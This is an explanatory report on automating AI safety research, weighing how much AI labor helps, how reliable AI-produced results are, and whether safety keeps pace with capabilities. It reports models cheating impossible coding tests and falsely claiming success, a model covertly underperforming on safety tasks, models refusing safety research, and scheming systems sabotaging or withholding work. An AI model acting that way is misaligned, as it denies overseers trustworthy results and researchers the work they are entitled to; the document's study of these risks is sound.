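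Hobbhahn expects AI systems as good as the best human safety researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He still recommends it because he wants each AI system to help make the next one safer as soon as it arrives, which requires starting months or years ahead. Africa thinks the field should now stop funding people mainly to carry out experiments and instead invest in those with good judgment about what to study. Transformer predicts that human-led safety research will look increasingly quixotic as AI systems take over the work of making models smarter.

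But AI could become dangerous before it has sped up alignment research much. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast from January 2026, predicts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times as fast before safety research does. Its author spent only about a week on it and asks readers to take it lightly. The recommendations, which are similar to Hobbhahn's, are to build benchmarks and write research proposals now, and to give safety researchers special access to new systems.

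Even a modest chance that AI becomes dangerous before it automates alignment research greatly raises the expected value of early research. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that AI becomes dangerous while 600 people are still doing essentially all alignment research. Otherwise, the additive model holds, and AI adds labor equal to 600,000 researchers for the last six months. If the benefit of research depends on the percentage it adds to the total, more than 90% of the expected value of one researcher who starts today comes from the case without AI labor. That one-in-five chance alone gives early research at least a fifth of the value it would have if nobody expected automation.

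## Errors and sabotage in safety research done by AI systems

A researcher-year of AI labor is worth as much as a human one only if people can rely on the results. Suppose AI systems do a million researcher-years of alignment research and write many convincing papers, some with serious mistakes that nobody notices. People who can't tell which papers are wrong must either trust all of them less or risk acting on a false one. A much smaller body of human work checked by other experts could be more useful.

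Automated research could convince a developer that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to mislead anyone. Bowkis and colleagues reach this conclusion in an argument that deliberately leaves out scheming.

### How mistakes get through review

They reason roughly like this:

1. Before deploying a new agent, a developer needs an accurate estimate of the probability that the agent is scheming.
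2. Nobody can measure this directly, because the direct test would be to give the agent a real chance to cause serious harm and see what it does.
3. Researchers therefore measure substitutes, such as how honestly the agent answers test questions or how well a safety method works on a weaker model.
4. Someone must judge how much these results reveal about the agent's behavior in real use. This judgment has no clear standard, and people make it badly in systematic ways.
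5. Agents that learn from human judgments learn the same mistakes, and human reviewers tend to miss them.
6. The final estimate can therefore be badly wrong even after it has passed every review.

Much depends on step 4. Many tasks are easy to judge even without a clear standard. Few people could define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people agree on which pictures do. It is much harder to judge whether an honesty test on today's models is relevant to a far more capable one, and experts who disagree have no known answer to check against.

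Review also changes which kinds of mistakes remain. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 papers contain a serious mistake. Reviewers have a 95% chance of catching each of 80 easy mistakes and a 10% chance of catching each of the 20 hard ones. After review, four easy mistakes and 18 hard ones remain on average. The papers are more reliable overall, but more than 80% of the remaining mistakes are the kind that reviewers miss 90% of the time. A second review by similar people would find only about two of those 18.

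An agent trained on reviewers' approval gets the same reward for a correct result as for a mistake they miss, so its mistakes may become harder to spot over time.

Science usually recovers from bad judgment because later work exposes it. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, but gave up the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this process, because a developer might discover the mistake only after deploying a misaligned system. This is a strong objection to trusting a final safety assessment, but it applies less to everyday research, where people who try to build on a false claim about a current model often discover the error before it does any harm.

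### Why AI mistakes may be harder to find

Alignment research done by humans also gets little independent checking. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample was tiny and one person classified all the papers, but even the upper end of the statistical range for the share of papers citing such a check is only 28%.

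Bowkis and colleagues nevertheless expect AI mistakes to be harder to find than human ones. One reason is that training puts AI systems under more pressure to produce work that people approve of than human researchers face. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might give a scheming test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model taking it. The name is easy to change, but a reviewer who has only checked human work may not look at it.

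The amount of research also makes checking harder. Reviewers with more papers to read have to hurry, and a safety assessment that draws on thousands of papers has more hidden connections between them. Eventually, people may be unable to find mistakes in some solutions because they can't follow the concepts those solutions depend on.

Agents may also start to invent the measures that other agents optimize for, whereas people defined the score in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment. If an agent proposed a flawed measure and others adopted it, the flaw would affect every later result that relied on the measure.

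Current models already write convincing false proofs and overstate unfinished work. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts. These figures are evidence that AI systems make such errors, but weaker evidence that reviewers will miss them, because people can still catch many of them fairly easily.

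Another advantage of human research, according to Carlsmith, is that people know something about who produced it. A detective believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because few suspects could invent one, but the same alibi would prove little if it came from a superintelligence, which could. Researchers likewise trust a colleague's paper partly because they have reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, and they may have no such evidence about an AI system. This weakens Leike's argument that people who can't recognize a good AI proposal wouldn't recognize a good human one either.

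### Many studies with the same flaw

Papers that contain no mistakes can still mislead people who combine them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that the agent's successor isn't scheming. If the ten are independent, the risk is low. But they may all assume the same theory of what drives an AI system's behavior, and if that theory is false, the evidence in all ten fails.

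Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a developer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the new agent is scheming. Each paper reports a test that an honest agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time, and the new agent passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case a scheming agent would pass every test. The chance of scheming is then

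(0.9/1,024 + 0.1) / (0.9/1,024 + 0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%.

A thousand more papers based on the same theory would leave it at 9%.

Statisticians have a standard formula for evidence that partly overlaps. If n equally reliable studies of the same question have errors with an average correlation of r, they carry as much weight as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent studies. When r is 0, all n studies count in full, and when r is 1, they count as a single study. With 1,000 studies and a correlation of 0.1, the result is about ten. A million studies would also count as ten, because the result can never exceed 1/r. This example is only an illustration, and Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate the correlation.

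In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used the formula to measure how independent AI judges are. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth about twice as many independent votes as the nine models. Choosing models from different developers hardly helped, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

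*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.21 on a different task. At that correlation, ten AI judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones. Both studies used short questions with a few possible answers, and the correlation could be higher or lower when AI systems judge research.

If 600,000 AI reviewers assessed the safety of one system and their errors had a correlation of 0.1, they would count as ten independent reviewers, while 600 human reviewers whose errors had a correlation of 0.05 would count as 19. But the formula applies only to evidence about the same question. A thousand studies of different questions can still produce a thousand useful answers, and a search for a better training method needs only one success on a reliable test. Shared mistakes are therefore most harmful to the overall safety assessment, where many results bear on one question.

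The correlation between errors is also hard to know in advance. AI systems share training data, human reviewers share biases, and both may rely on the same methods. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the correlation could change suddenly, for instance if a new agent gained an ability that many earlier papers had assumed it lacked. Models of mortgage risk failed in a similar way in 2008, because analysts had estimated the correlations from a period when house prices only rose.

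A developer could base its assessment on a few key papers, but if an agent chose them, people would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could instead run a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research found. The developer would score these studies by how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People would have much less to read. But a good score wouldn't rule out a mistake that all the original papers shared, because new studies that faithfully captured their findings would repeat it.

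### Research that people can check

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks people can check much alignment research well. He classifies research by how people check it, regardless of the skills needed to produce it.

Research is easiest to evaluate when people can check whether a number improves, as in much capabilities research and the agents' attempts to fix ten alignment failures. Ordinary science takes more judgment, because people have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can still test a theory's predictions or check its mathematics. People can evaluate conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasts of the distant future, only by thinking and arguing, and no result settles the question before they have to decide. Carlsmith wouldn't count relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because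 people could test its predictions.

He regards most experimental work on alignment as ordinary science, about as easy to judge as work in biology or physics. Alignment researchers even have some advantages, since they can inspect every part of a model and repeat experiments at computer speed. Definitions of agency and arguments about how AI could become dangerous are more often conceptual, and overall safety assessments are at least partly conceptual.

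He suggests several kinds of experiment that could improve the checking of conceptual research, and that AI systems could run in huge numbers. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the system to reach the same results. They could put deliberate mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps people find ones they had missed. They could also study how models trained on easy problems behave on harder ones that people can still check, which would help predict how the models behave on problems that people can't check.

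Carlsmith is also cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He compares this to building an AI that can do physics, which might not require much new physics.

Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments, using tasks that only specialists can judge. They also agree with Carlsmith that combining evidence into a safety assessment takes judgment, and that a mistake there could be catastrophic.

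But Bowkis and colleagues think the problem reaches further into experimental work than he thinks, because even a routine experiment involves many small judgments. An agent that searches a model for bad behavior has to decide which behaviors to look for and how to interpret what it finds. They also doubt that people can use existing methods to check the answer to a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, a common proposal for supervising AI. Some of the easier questions will still need expert judgment, and nobody has a good way to combine the answers when their errors are correlated.

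The disagreement is largely about whether a checking method that works on questions with known answers also works on questions without them. Carlsmith's experiments could show that a method works in many fields, but most of those fields would have known answers to compare it with. Even between fields with right answers, a method may carry over only partly, as the weaker results on code in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study showed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

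Starting with experiments still seems sensible, because better checking helps even if it remains imperfect. But this takes time, which a developer would need to spend before relying on AI systems for conceptual research.

### Deliberate sabotage and withheld effort

A scheming system might undermine research on purpose, either by producing flawed work that looks sound or by withholding good work it could do. A perfect reviewer would catch the flawed work but couldn't review an idea the system never offered. The developer might then conclude that the problem was too hard for current AI, and lose months in which the system could have been solving it.

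Scheming also calls for stricter review. Carlsmith compares a manager who worries that an employee will make mistakes or angle for a good performance review with one who suspects an employee of trying to ruin the company. Scientists have mostly reviewed work by people who weren't trying to sabotage it, so their good record in physics and biology is weak evidence that they would catch a capable saboteur. Success at automating those fields would also be less reassuring about automating alignment research, because a scheming system might do honest work in biology and hold back only on alignment.

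In April 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and plausible that the first systems able to do top-level alignment research wouldn't be either. His view is less reassuring now that GPT-6 Astra has covertly underperformed on safety research tasks.

Open refusal is a milder problem than unnoticed withholding of effort, because a developer can see a refusal and retrain the model or use another one. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 refused safety-related research tasks much more often than general ones, sometimes saying they weren't comfortable with the research. OpenAI's GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4.1 refused far less often. Sonnet 4.5 also twice refused to help the researchers with their own AI research.

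Using AI systems to find out how to make AI trustworthy is partly circular, because people can rely on the findings only if those systems are already trustworthy. The problem is smallest when findings are easy to check. For example, anyone can check the claimed factors of a number by multiplying them. Conceptual research is most affected, because people may have little reason to accept a finding except their trust in the system.

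Carlsmith thinks developers might escape the circle if the first capable systems turn out not to scheme, or if people can detect and prevent scheming with help from less capable systems. Developers could also have systems they don't trust do research that people can check very thoroughly, while preventing those systems from doing harm in other ways. He finds this option scary and would first look for a different plan, such as holding back AI development. If developers do use it, he thinks they should stop once they know how to rule out scheming.

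This last option works best for experiments and mathematics, but deciding whether a new system is safe also requires conceptual judgment. People would have to make that judgment themselves or have an independent reason to trust the AI systems that helped them.

### The effect on the exchange rate

Let q be the value of a researcher-year of AI labor as a share of a human one. In the additive model, 600 people and AI labor equal to 600,000 researchers do useful work equal to

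600 + q × 600,000

researcher-years in a year. One more late year is then worth 6,600 added researchers working for a year if q is 0.01, and only 1,200 if q is 0.001, instead of 600,600. The lowest figure isn't absurd. If people knew that AI-written papers often contained hidden mistakes, they might reasonably learn no more from a million of them than from a thousand human papers.

q will vary between kinds of research. It may be close to 1 for methods that a reliable test can score and far lower for conceptual arguments. Better checking could raise q across a large amount of AI labor. With 300,000 researcher-years of AI labor, as in the earlier six-month example, raising q from 0.01 to 0.02 would add 3,000 useful researcher-years, equal to five years of work by the present field. If ten people spent ten years achieving this, they would contribute 30 times as much as they would by doing ordinary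 research.

The value of q can also fall below zero, because a confident wrong result can do more harm than no result. Suppose the developer in the example of the ten tests will deploy the new agent once it calculates that the chance of scheming is below 1%, and it wrongly treats the tests as independent. After three passed tests, it calculates a risk of 11% and holds the agent back. After ten, it calculates a risk of 0.1% and deploys an agent that has a 9% chance of scheming. The seven extra tests turned a good decision into a bad one, so the developer would have done better without the time it spent on them. If it had used that time to test the shared theory, it might have found out whether the first three results were evidence against scheming.

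## Whether AI labor speeds up capabilities and safety equally

Safety research that people can rely on may still fall behind, because developers can use the same AI systems for capabilities research. If capabilities advance faster too, AI becomes dangerous sooner and less time remains for safety. What matters is how much safety research people and AI systems finish while capabilities advance by a given amount:

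safety research = (safety rate / capabilities rate) × (safety speed-up / capabilities speed-up) × capabilities progress

Capabilities and safety research each have a rate, which is how fast the field would advance without AI labor, and a speed-up, which is how many times faster it advances with AI labor. If both fields advance ten times as fast, ten years of progress take one year, and each step in capabilities comes with as much safety research as before. If capabilities advance ten times as fast and safety research five times as fast, each step in capabilities comes with half as much safety research as before.

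The earlier example, in which AI systems do alignment research for six months before they become too dangerous to use, implicitly assumes that AI labor speeds up alignment research much more than capabilities research. Suppose the capabilities progress in those six months would take five years without AI labor, a tenfold speedup. A field of 600 people would do 3,000 researcher-years of alignment research in five years. AI labor equal to 600,000 researchers would do 300,000 in six months, a thousandfold speedup. If capabilities research also sped up a thousandfold, AI would become too dangerous to use in less than two days, and the total would again be 3,000 researcher-years.

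A halt in capabilities research avoids this problem. If AI labor makes safety research ten times as fast, a one-month halt allows as much safety research as ten months would without AI, however much AI could have sped up capabilities. A slowdown also helps, because cutting the capabilities speed-up from tenfold to fivefold doubles the safety research done for each step in capabilities.

It also matters which field speeds up first. Suppose capabilities research becomes ten times as fast in 2030 and safety research does so only in 2032. In those two years, capabilities research makes 20 years' worth of progress and safety research makes two. The 18-year gap stops growing after 2032, but it closes only if safety research then moves faster than capabilities research.

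### How easily people can check the results

Much capabilities research comes with a score that shows whether a new method works. Developers can also reward AI systems for improving such scores, which makes the systems better at this kind of research. Safety researchers have fewer scores they can trust. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that if AI systems try to hide their misbehavior, it becomes hard to tell whether safety is improving.

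A reader of Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research went further and argued that capabilities research may be easier to automate, in which case no amount of work on automating alignment could remove the difference. The reader reasoned that capabilities research can eventually be judged by objective measures, such as revenue or, later, the world's production of chips and electricity, whereas people have only their own fallible judgment of whether a system is aligned. Capabilities researchers can also fail and try again. Work on automating alignment could still reduce the difference, since Chen and colleagues turned ten alignment failures into scores that agents could improve.

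Carlsmith takes some comfort from the fact that some capabilities research, and much of the other work that companies would like to automate, is also hard to judge, which gives companies good reason to pay for better ways of checking it. But mistakes in those fields may do less harm, and a method that is good enough for them may not be good enough for alignment. Automating science in general could also help too late, when capabilities research has already sped up and AI systems are more likely to scheme.

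### Computing power

AI labor could speed up safety research more than capabilities research, even if most of the labor went to capabilities, because capabilities research needs a great deal of computing power. Once AI systems can do research, the supply of researchers grows much faster than the supply of chips. Capabilities researchers would then have to wait for chips to test their ideas in large training runs. Much safety research uses small experiments or existing models, and some theoretical work needs no experiments.

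As a simple model, suppose progress in a field is proportional to

labor^a × compute^(1 − a),

where a is between 0 and 1 and is higher in fields that depend more on labor. Suppose labor grows a thousandfold and computing power stays the same. A field with an a of 0.3 then speeds up about 8 times, and a field with an a of 0.7 about 126 times. If capabilities were the first field and safety the second, the ratio of the speed-ups would be about 16.

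Those values of a are invented. For a more modest example, Redwood Research guessed in April 2026 that AI progress goes twice as fast when researchers work about five times as fast. If safety research needed no extra chips, it would go about five times as fast, for a ratio of about 2.5.

The argument is weaker if labor can replace computing power in capabilities research, for instance because better researchers learn more from each experiment. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates conflict on whether it can. AI agents also use computing power, so a laboratory that runs more of them has less left for experiments in capabilities or safety.

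Some safety research also needs a lot of computing power. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, partly by looking for features, the internal patterns that stand for concepts. When Anthropic looked for features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, it thought that finding them all would take much more computing power than training the model had. Anthropic has also argued that it needs to build leading AI systems to do safety research on them. That is compatible with the argument from computing power if researchers only have to study these systems, but not if they have to train new ones repeatedly.

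Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026) predicts that making AI systems trustworthy enough to take over safety research will benefit more from labor, relative to computing power, than capabilities research will. If so, more plentiful AI labor would speed up this work more than it would speed up capabilities research.

Redwood Research also asks how much safety work each advance in capabilities would require. It defines a "tax" as the effort needed to keep systems at a given capability level trustworthy, as a share of the effort needed to reach that level. The tax could be close to zero if someone finds a method that keeps working as systems become more capable. It could also be far above 100%, with ten times as much effort going into safety as into capabilities. Redwood Research expects the tax to become small eventually, though the total safety effort required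 before then might be large.

With 600 people working on safety and 30,000 on capabilities, the world now puts about 2% as much effort into safety as into capabilities. If the tax turned out to be 10%, meaning that safety needed 10% as much effort as capabilities, AI labor would have to speed up safety five times as much as capabilities to reach that level.

### What companies have reason to automate

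Companies choose how to divide their AI labor. In the additive model, safety speeds up more than capabilities whenever its share of the AI labor is larger than its share of the human researchers. The table shows what happens if companies divide AI labor equal to 600,000 researchers between safety, which has 600 human researchers, and capabilities, which has 30,000.

| Share of AI labor for safety | Safety speed-up | Capabilities speed-up | Ratio |
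|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 20.8 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 21 | 20.6 | 1.0 |
| 6% | 61 | 19.8 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 201 | 17.0 | 11.8 |

Safety received roughly 6% of research computing power in Anthropic's sample week. If every company gave safety 6% of its AI labor, safety would speed up about three times as much as capabilities, or about 1.8 times as much with square-root returns. Both estimates are favorable to safety because they assume AI labor is equally productive in both fields.

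The average share is also a poor guide to which safety problems receive the labor. Redwood Research expects companies to work hard on getting AI systems to follow instructions in short tasks that people can check, because customers notice when the systems fail. Companies also have reason to fix faults that interfere with automated capabilities research. They have much less reason to work on scheming, since a scheming system that is waiting for its chance looks at least as good on tests as an honest one. So AI labor could speed up safety research a great deal on average while little of it goes to scheming, the most dangerous problem.

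### Data, new ideas and scheming

Capabilities research has more papers and open code for AI systems to learn from than safety research does. Safety researchers could reduce this disadvantage with fairly little effort by publishing their notes and failed experiments, or by recording their discussions of which ideas to pursue.

AI systems have also been better at engineering than at coming up with new ideas. Making a training run use its chips more efficiently is mostly engineering, whereas alignment theory depends mostly on new ideas. But much safety research also involves a lot of engineering, such as building monitoring systems or tests for dangerous capabilities.

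Scheming could also lower the ratio, because a scheming system might hold back only on safety research. If honest systems would speed up safety research tenfold and a scheming system withheld half of that progress, safety research would speed up only fivefold, while the capabilities speed-up would stay the same.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, argues that progress in alignment research depends more on building institutional capacity than on having more capable AI. It disputes the idea that alignment research will become more productive as AI improves, which some researchers and forecasters have relied on to predict that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If the paper is right, laboratories that had already organized their capabilities research around AI labor could speed it up as soon as a better model arrived, while safety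 teams were still working out how to use it.

### Scoring ten fields of research

The January 2026 forecast that most capabilities research will become ten times as fast before safety research does is based on an attempt to weigh these differences. Its author scored five fields of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher score meant that AI could speed up the field more easily.

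The safety fields were interpretability, alignment theory, scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily check), AI control (preventing harm from systems that may be misaligned) and tests for dangerous capabilities. The capabilities fields were algorithms for initial training, methods for later training, training data production, software that lets a model act as an agent, and the efficiency of training and running models.

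The author skimmed papers and reports on the daily work in each field before scoring it, and also asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for scores. The author's judgment counted for five-eighths of the final score and the models' for three-eighths. The average scores for each group of five are below.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results are easy to check | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
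| Labor matters more than computing power | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| More engineering than new ideas | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Tasks are short | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 |
| Companies want to automate it | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 |
| Little risk from scheming | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 |
| Data is available | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 |
| **Weighted average** | | **5.21** | **6.45** |

Although the averages differ, some scores for safety and capabilities research overlap. Interpretability, AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities all scored higher than algorithms for initial training, which need enormous computing power. Alignment theory had the lowest score, at 4.04.

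The first two factors have equal weight and almost cancel out. Most of the advantage for capabilities therefore comes from the need for new ideas, the risk of scheming and the interests of companies.

The author warns that the conclusion is sensitive to the weights, and changing just one can reverse it. If the weight on computing power rises from 2.5 to about 5.4 and the others stay the same, the two averages become equal. Someone who thinks a shortage of chips will limit capabilities research more than anything else could therefore accept every score in the table and still expect safety to speed up first. The weight on checking matters less, since capabilities would stay very slightly ahead even if it were zero.

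A weighted average also lets a strength make up for any weakness. Alignment theory scored 10 for needing little computing power, but that is of limited use if nobody can tell whether the research is right. With a geometric mean, which penalizes very low scores more heavily, alignment theory falls to 2.7 and the group averages become 4.6 for safety and 6.2 for capabilities. The geometric mean seems closer to how bottlenecks work, so the original method may score safety too high.

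The scores also don't measure how large either speed-up will be, since a field with a score of 6 won't necessarily speed up twice as much as one with a score of 3. The model leaves out how well researchers can divide the work and which parts people will still have to do. It assumes a lasting difference between the fields, but an advance in AI might speed up all of them at nearly the same time.

One commenter disagreed with the scores for task length. The commenter expected future systems to do well on tasks that take people hours and fail on tasks that take months, which would hold back capabilities research much more than many areas of alignment research. The commenter saw a substantial chance that the two fields will speed up together and a substantial chance that capabilities will speed up first. This uncertainty is more reasonable than confidence in either order, because the ranking of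 the averages is easily reversed.

### One system that can do both

Leike acknowledged in 2022 that an AI system able to do alignment research could probably do capabilities research too. Some critics consider this a basic flaw in plans to automate alignment research. Proponents have to explain why developers will use their AI systems to solve alignment without also using them to make AI more capable.

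In one reply, a commenter distinguished whether the plan would work if developers invested heavily in it from whether it will work with the investment they are likely to make. The commenter thought that having AI systems do alignment research properly might require a delay of about two years in a typical case, and perhaps considerably more, which would be difficult but not impossible to accept. On this view, the same system can do both capabilities and safety research, and the danger comes from how its owners use it.

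Another reply compares using AI for safety research with leaving it out. Suppose AI systems already exist that speed up capabilities research tenfold. If nobody uses them for safety, each step in capabilities comes with a tenth as much safety research as before. Using them to speed up safety research tenfold as well restores the old amount. The critics' objection is therefore a poor reason to keep existing AI systems out of safety research.

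If AI labor speeds up capabilities and safety research equally, there is good reason not to build automated researchers sooner for the sake of alignment. Having them earlier would not increase the amount of safety research done for each step in capabilities, but it would bring forward the date when AI becomes dangerous. For each year that date moves forward, a field of 600 people loses 600 researcher-years. OpenAI has made an automated AI researcher a priority partly because it could work on alignment, so its plan depends on either AI labor speeding up safety more than capabilities or OpenAI being willing to hold back capabilities once the system exists.

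Alignment research might also be largely finished at some point, whereas capabilities developers can always look for a better algorithm. If AI systems found an alignment method that kept working on more capable successors, later advances in capabilities would need little further alignment research. Equal speed-ups would then be enough, provided that researchers found the method in time.

### Speeding up the abilities that safety needs

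Developers could try to improve the ratio by working on the abilities that matter most for safety research. Redwood Research proposes this to prepare for handing work off to AI systems, which would need to be good at messy conceptual research, foreseeing safety problems, and making strategic decisions with little feedback. Companies will improve coding and other skills anyway, but they may not prioritize these abilities.

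The aim is to be able to fully automate safety research earlier relative to when AI systems gain even more dangerous abilities. People could then hand this research over to a less capable system, which would be easier to supervise and less likely to scheme. Redwood Research would aim for systems about as capable as top human experts. It thinks such systems might run more than 30 times as fast as people, so there would be little reason to wait for smarter ones.

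A developer could train its systems on conceptual tasks that can be scored, such as forecasting, or games in which players must decide without a reliable model of the situation. It could hire experts to produce examples and grade answers. It could also test which kinds of training improve the abilities it wants and use more of those. For some safety methods, an extreme but narrow ability, such as skill at proofs in one area of mathematics, might be enough.

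The potential gain is large because even a small change in dates can add a lot of AI labor. Suppose the work brings forward the date when AI systems can do alignment research by two months, and the date when AI becomes too dangerous to use by one month. AI systems then have an extra month to do the research. If their labor equals that of 600,000 researchers, that month adds 50,000 researcher-years, while the 600 human researchers lose only 50 because their work ends a month earlier.

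Redwood Research hopes that AI systems that start out aligned and wise enough will make each later generation more aligned and wiser. It guesses that such systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead over competitors, such as one month. That figure is a personal judgment, and much of the difficulty is in making the first systems aligned and wise enough.

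In a 2026 response, a critic of such proposals gave several reasons to consider them a bad bet. Poor judgment, weak conceptual reasoning and unreliability on questions without a known answer hold back capabilities research as well as safety research. Training a model on one skill also tends to affect others. Training on logic puzzles, for example, has improved models' performance on unrelated mathematics tests. Asking a model to think step by step, which looked like a minor trick for getting better answers, helped lead to today's reasoning models.

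The critic also worried about work that depends on calendar time. Suppose a new training method raises the safety speed-up from 5 to 10 and the capabilities speed-up from 10 to 12. Each step in capabilities comes with two-thirds more safety research. But ten years' worth of capabilities progress takes ten months instead of twelve, which leaves less time to campaign for a pause or to develop ways of verifying how countries use their chips. More AI labor for safety wouldn't necessarily help the campaign, since the companies opposing it would probably have even better AI systems.

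The critic's other main objection was that a lack of trust in models will limit automated alignment research more than a lack of ability. Models still flatter users and break the rules their developers set, and more capable models may develop worse faults. Companies will probably improve conceptual reasoning anyway, so safety researchers might do more good by working on alignment directly, for instance by making it harder for models to tell when someone is testing them.

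This objection could eliminate the gain in the example with the extra month. If a researcher-year of AI labor is worth only a thousandth of a human one because people can't trust the results, the 50,000 extra AI researcher-years are worth 50 human ones, which is exactly what the human researchers lose.

The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Redwood Research accepts that some general speed-up may be unavoidable, and sees little value in work that only makes AI systems more useful, except perhaps very late, when nothing else would remove an obstacle. The critic wasn't certain that the proposals would do net harm, and said they would change their mind if someone showed that a narrow ability had improved through a method with no wider use.

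Nobody in the exchange offered such an example, and the history of step-by-step reasoning suggests one may be hard to find. This supports the critic's view of broad training in conceptual reasoning, at least until people have better reasons to trust the systems' output. It is less of a problem for abilities AI systems already have, since using those for safety doesn't require making any system more capable.

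Mathematics is a promising area for using AI labor on safety. In May 2026, one advocate of theoretical research expected AI to be close to superhuman at mathematics by early 2027. The advocate also thought that almost nobody was building the tools to turn more than $100 million of computing power into mathematics useful for safety.

### What people have measured

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether AI had raised the productivity of safety teams and other teams by different amounts. They proposed 14 measures of how AI is changing AI research, and recommended three of them to companies that want to compare progress in automating safety and capabilities research:

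- **Benchmarks** test AI systems on research tasks from both fields. They are cheap to run, but existing ones mostly cover software engineering and include too few safety tasks.
- **Staff surveys** ask researchers on each team how much AI helps them. They are also easy to run, but people can badly misjudge how much faster AI makes them.
- **Controlled experiments** compare people working alone, AI systems working alone, and the two together. They give better evidence, but a company has to recruit skilled researchers and design comparable tasks.

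Even a good experiment would measure how much AI speeds up individual tasks, but by Amdahl's law the whole field can speed up much less than those tasks do.

A fair comparison would also have to count how many results are correct. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies check past AI-produced code and analyses and record how many had defects at each level of human review. Suppose AI triples the number of results in both fields, but 40% of the safety results are wrong, compared with 10% of the capabilities results. If human results are equally reliable in both fields, the speed-up in correct safety results is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, times the speed-up in correct capabilities results.

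Capabilities researchers can measure progress by choosing a fixed level of performance and calculating how much less computing power a model needs to reach it each year. A sudden, large increase in the yearly reduction would be a sign that AI labor was speeding up the field. Safety researchers can't do the same because they have no agreed level of safety to hold fixed. A model that scores better on a safety test may also only have learned to recognize the test.

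The figures that laboratories and outside evaluators have released also don't show whether AI speeds up safety work as much as capabilities work. OpenAI's count of agent-workdays covers its whole research organization, and METR's finding that the pace of development at Anthropic doubled in a year describes AI progress as a whole. Anthropic's 6% measures how much computing power safety work received, not how much faster the work went.

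If METR's estimate is right and capabilities at Anthropic now advance twice as fast as a year ago, the company's safety research also has to go twice as fast for each step in capabilities to come with as much safety research as before.

Forecasts have mostly treated AI research as a single category too. In an exercise run by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 20% chance that AI research would be moving three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8%. Neither estimate is broken down by type of research.

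Companies could start to fill this gap with information they already have or could easily collect. A regular survey that separated safety teams from the teams that train new models would take little effort and would show whether the difference between them was growing. For measures that would reveal commercial secrets, Chan and colleagues suggest sharing the results only with outside auditors or key government officials.

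## Whether late time will be available and used for safety

Holding capabilities back while AI systems keep working on safety would add safety research even if AI labor speeds up both fields equally. But this late time will be available only if a developer or a government holds capabilities back, and competition gives each of them a reason not to.

### How a lead turns into late time

A developer's lead is the time its competitors need to reach its current level of technology. In Finnveden's model, when a cautious developer pauses, its remaining lead becomes late time. Until then, the developer keeps its lead by advancing as fast as its competitors and leaking nothing.

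Competitors may catch up sooner than their present speed suggests. If their own AI systems triple their speed, they will make six months of progress in two months. Finnveden concluded that a leader whose competitors will use AI to speed up capabilities research has to do so before they do, and continue until the danger forces it to slow down. The cautious developer would therefore be racing its competitors for most of the time before its pause.

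Theft is the worst way to lose a lead, because the developer loses all of it at once. If thieves copy the leader's model, the model will mainly have helped less careful developers build superintelligence sooner. If the chance of theft is 5% each month, a developer that races for a year and then pauses for six months has only a 40% chance of getting through all 18 months without a theft. At 1% a month, it has an 83% chance, so better security would roughly double the chance of a full pause.

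A developer also loses some of its lead when it releases a system to customers, because the release tends to reveal how the developer built it. Keeping the system private protects the lead but gives up income that would pay for the next training run, which is expensive. Every extra safety check before the pause also gives competitors time to catch up.

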